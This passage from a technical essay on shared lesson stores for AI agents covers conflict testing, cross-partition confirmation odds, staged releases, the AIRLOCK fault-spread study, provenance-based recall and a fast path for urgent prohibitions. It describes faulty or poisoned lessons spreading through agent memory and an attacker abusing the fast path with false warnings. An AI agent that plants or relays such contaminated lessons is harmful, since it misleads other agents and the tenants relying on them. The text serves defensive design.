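Two lessons that are harmless alone can cause failures together. Suppose Alder's lesson is to rerun a failed test, because many failures are temporary, and Birch already has a lesson to stop after two attempts at the same problem. A Birch agent that reads both may use its two attempts to rerun the test and then stop without fixing anything.

The step from Warm to Hot is meant to catch such conflicts. The system starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the Warm skill that improves results the most, until no remaining skill helps. When Shang and colleagues skipped this step, the set grew from 37 skills to 58 and success fell from 72% to 64%. Conflicts between skills could explain the drop, but the agent also had much more to read.

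Fifteen skills have 32,768 possible combinations, which is too many to test. Adding one skill at a time takes far fewer tests, but it can miss two skills that help only when an agent has both. Since every partition has different lessons, Alder can't rule out conflicts with Birch's lessons. Birch may need to repeat the test when its lessons change.

### Seeking confirmation in other partitions

An operator can also wait until other partitions discover the same lesson for themselves. Suppose there are ten partitions, and the operator promotes a lesson once three of them have it. If each partition arrives at the lesson with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that it passes is:

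P = Σ C(10, i) pⁱ(1 − p)¹⁰⁻ⁱ, for i from 3 to 10

C(10, i) is the number of ways to choose i partitions out of ten. A false lesson that arises with probability 0.05 in each partition passes 1.2% of the time, while a true one that each partition finds with probability 0.6 passes 98.8% of the time.

But the false lessons may not be independent. Suppose 20% of them come from a bias in the model that all ten partitions use. Every partition then stores these lessons, so they always pass. The other 80% still pass 1.2% of the time, so about 21% of all false lessons pass (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.012).

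The table compares three possible rules. The last column applies to a true lesson that each partition finds with probability 0.2, perhaps because the problem is rare.

| Partitions required | False lessons that pass, all independent | False lessons that pass, 20% from a shared bias | Common true lessons that pass | Rare true lessons that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 8.6% | 27% | 99.8% | 62% |
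| 3 of 10 | 1.2% | 21% | 98.8% | 32% |
| 5 of 10 | under 0.01% | 20% | 83% | 3% |

Requiring five partitions instead of three does almost nothing about the shared bias, but it blocks nearly all the rare true lessons, which are often the ones small partitions most need from others. A practical test is still a better check for errors that all the partitions share.

Waiting for confirmation also means letting other partitions fail. If each partition meets a problem about once a year, three of the ten will have met it after about four months, even if each one learns from its first failure.

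Only agents in partitions that haven't already received the lesson can confirm it, so the operator needs to know which lessons each agent had read when it wrote a new one.

### Releasing the lesson to a few partitions

Once a lesson has passed these tests, the operator can release it to two or three partitions first, as in a staggered software deployment. The length of the trial should depend on how often agents use the lesson. If a lesson makes an agent fail in one of every five uses, the chance of seeing no failures in four uses is still 41%. With 14 uses, the chance falls to 4%.

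Similar partitions without the lesson can serve as a comparison group. A person should also check some of the runs that seem successful, because plausible wrong answers don't show up in failure counts.

Unlike cold skills, which agents never read, a lesson on trial can already influence what agents write. During a trial, the system should therefore mark every new lesson from an agent that has read the one on trial, and not promote those lessons until the trial ends.

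### How far a fault has spread when the alarm sounds

Someone may notice a bad lesson only after many agents have used it. In *AIRLOCK*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) studied a similar delay in groups of agents that pass data to each other while they work. They introduced faulty data into seven workflows and raised the alarm late. In the median case, the fault had by then reached five tasks, or 48% of those it would have reached without intervention.

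They also tested a smart-home service in which an assistant read a faulty schedule and kept it in memory. When the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant started work, the assistant had already sent 7 faulty commands to a lamp. Withdrawing the schedule then didn't prevent another 13, because the assistant still had it in memory. When the alarm came before the assistant had read the schedule, withdrawing the schedule prevented every faulty command.

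Airlock, the researchers' own system, records what each agent has read and can trace a fault forward from its source. It blocked all 13 commands by withdrawing the assistant's permission to control the lamp. The assistant could still answer users, but many of its answers relied on the faulty schedule.

These faults spread through running tasks within seconds, and the researchers chose when the alarm would sound. The 48% figure is therefore not an estimate for a lesson store, where a fault might spread over days or weeks. But the smart-home test gives an operator good reason to check more than the original lesson once other agents have read it.

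### Recalling a lesson

Shang and colleagues measured what happens if a recall removes only the original skill. Success with the unchecked skills had fallen by 12.3 points from its peak. Removing the eight harmful source skills recovered 1.7 points, while also removing the skills derived from them recovered 6.7 points in total. One of the eight was about resolving conflicts in git, a tool that tracks changes to code. Two more skills about related operations were derived from it, and after its removal they still caused failures in four of seven git tasks.

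The researchers conclude that contamination is irreversible because later skills inherit the faulty reasoning of earlier ones. They argue that an operator must therefore check skills before agents can read them. Their results support early checks more strongly than they support irreversibility. With 50 tasks and three attempts at each, 1.7 points is only two or three attempts. The 5.6 points that stayed lost might also be due to the number of skills in the agent's instructions, which the analysis doesn't separate from inherited errors. And if an operator had saved a copy of the store after the third round, restoring it would bring back the earlier performance, though it would also remove every useful skill added since.

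#### Finding the derived lessons

A more selective recall needs provenance, meaning a record of which lessons an agent had read when it wrote each new one. The operator can follow these links from Alder's lesson to Birch's version, and from there to anything that Birch's agents wrote after reading it. Such records are feasible. In tests of MemClaw, Margalit and colleagues reconstructed all 50 chains of four derivation steps, with the correct writer at each step. In FederatedSkill, the server also logs the source and reason for every change it makes.

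Some of the linked lessons will be unaffected, because an agent may read a lesson without using it. If agents load the whole store for every task, every later lesson is suspect. If they read five of 200 lessons at a time, a given lesson will be linked to only about one in 40 later lessons. The operator can hide the suspect lessons from search, test them and restore those that pass.

Error reproduction through old run records leaves no such link, so the operator should trace those records too.

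A recall can also fail in the shared pool. In ShareMem, removing a lesson from a user's own collection doesn't automatically remove it from the pool, because the pool's model decides separately whether to remove it. Margalit and colleagues found that MemClaw's near-duplicate filter could reject a correction for being too similar to the entry it contradicted. For example, "The default page size is 5" differs from "The default page size is 20" by only one number. Corrections should therefore bypass such a filter.

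Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how to repair lessons derived from a bad one, or on whether a repair lasts once agents start learning again. They also note that recovery is harder to prove than an attack, because one success proves that an attack works, while a recovery has to hold wherever the same content could become active again. To check that it has held, an operator could search every partition for the withdrawn advice some weeks later.

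Even a complete recall of a lesson doesn't change the work agents have already done, so the operator should use the retrieval log to tell each tenant which of its completed tasks relied on the lesson.

### Urgent warnings

The full sequence can take weeks or months, which is too long for some warnings. Suppose Alder's agent discovers that version 4 of a backup tool sometimes deletes the old backup before it has finished the new one. If ten partitions each run the tool once a day and one run in 50 destroys a backup, they would lose about 24 backups during a four-month wait for confirmation. The facts about neutrons that Oak Ridge lacked were also an urgent warning.

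An operator could have a fast path for prohibitions, which tell agents not to do something, and keep the slow path for new procedures. A mistaken prohibition often only wastes some time, while a mistaken procedure can lead agents to take harmful actions. None of the systems described above has a separate path for urgent lessons, so the following design is an untested proposal.

| | Fast path for prohibitions | Slow path for procedures |
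|---|---|---|
| Evidence before release | One incident, confirmed by a log or a person | Tests on the receiver's tasks and confirmation elsewhere |
| First release | Every partition that uses the software | Two or three partitions |
| Wording | A form with fields for the action, the software version and the harm | Free text without confidential or local detail |
| Duration | A few days, unless tests support an extension | Until the operator recalls it |

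The form leaves little room for Alder's confidential details or for hidden instructions. The author must also state the version, so that agents can use the tool again after a repair.

However, a false prohibition can also do a lot of damage. Wu and colleagues assume that a false alarm about a harmless skill "costs only a retry", which may be true when a filter rejects one of several similar skills. But if the warning about the backup tool is wrong, banning the tool everywhere could leave all customers without new backups. An attacker could also use the fast path to spread a false warning that a security update destroys data.

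A false prohibition is also harder to discover than a false procedure, because agents that obey the prohibition never take the action that would prove it wrong. When agents follow a false procedure, they fail, and someone may notice.

The earlier comparison of a lesson's average benefit and harm also shows when to release a warning before testing it. If a correct warning saves 100 hours of work a day and a wrong one loses 10, the warning is worth releasing when its chance of being correct is above about 9%. If a wrong one loses 100 hours, because the ban stops all backups, that chance has to be above 50%.

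The operator can often make a wrong warning less harmful by changing what it requires. For example, a warning about the backup tool could require agents to make a second copy or ask a person before they run it, and customers would still get their backups. The fast path should exclude any prohibition that removes a safeguard, such as a ban on running tests, installing security updates or asking for approval. A prohibition like "Do no further checks once the build passes" can do as much harm as a bad procedure.

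Agents that obey a ban produce no evidence about whether it is still needed, so someone has to run the banned tool in a test environment before the ban expires. If the tool destroys a backup in one of every 50 runs, about 150 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. If it never happens, the operator can let the ban lapse and keep a milder warning to make a second copy.
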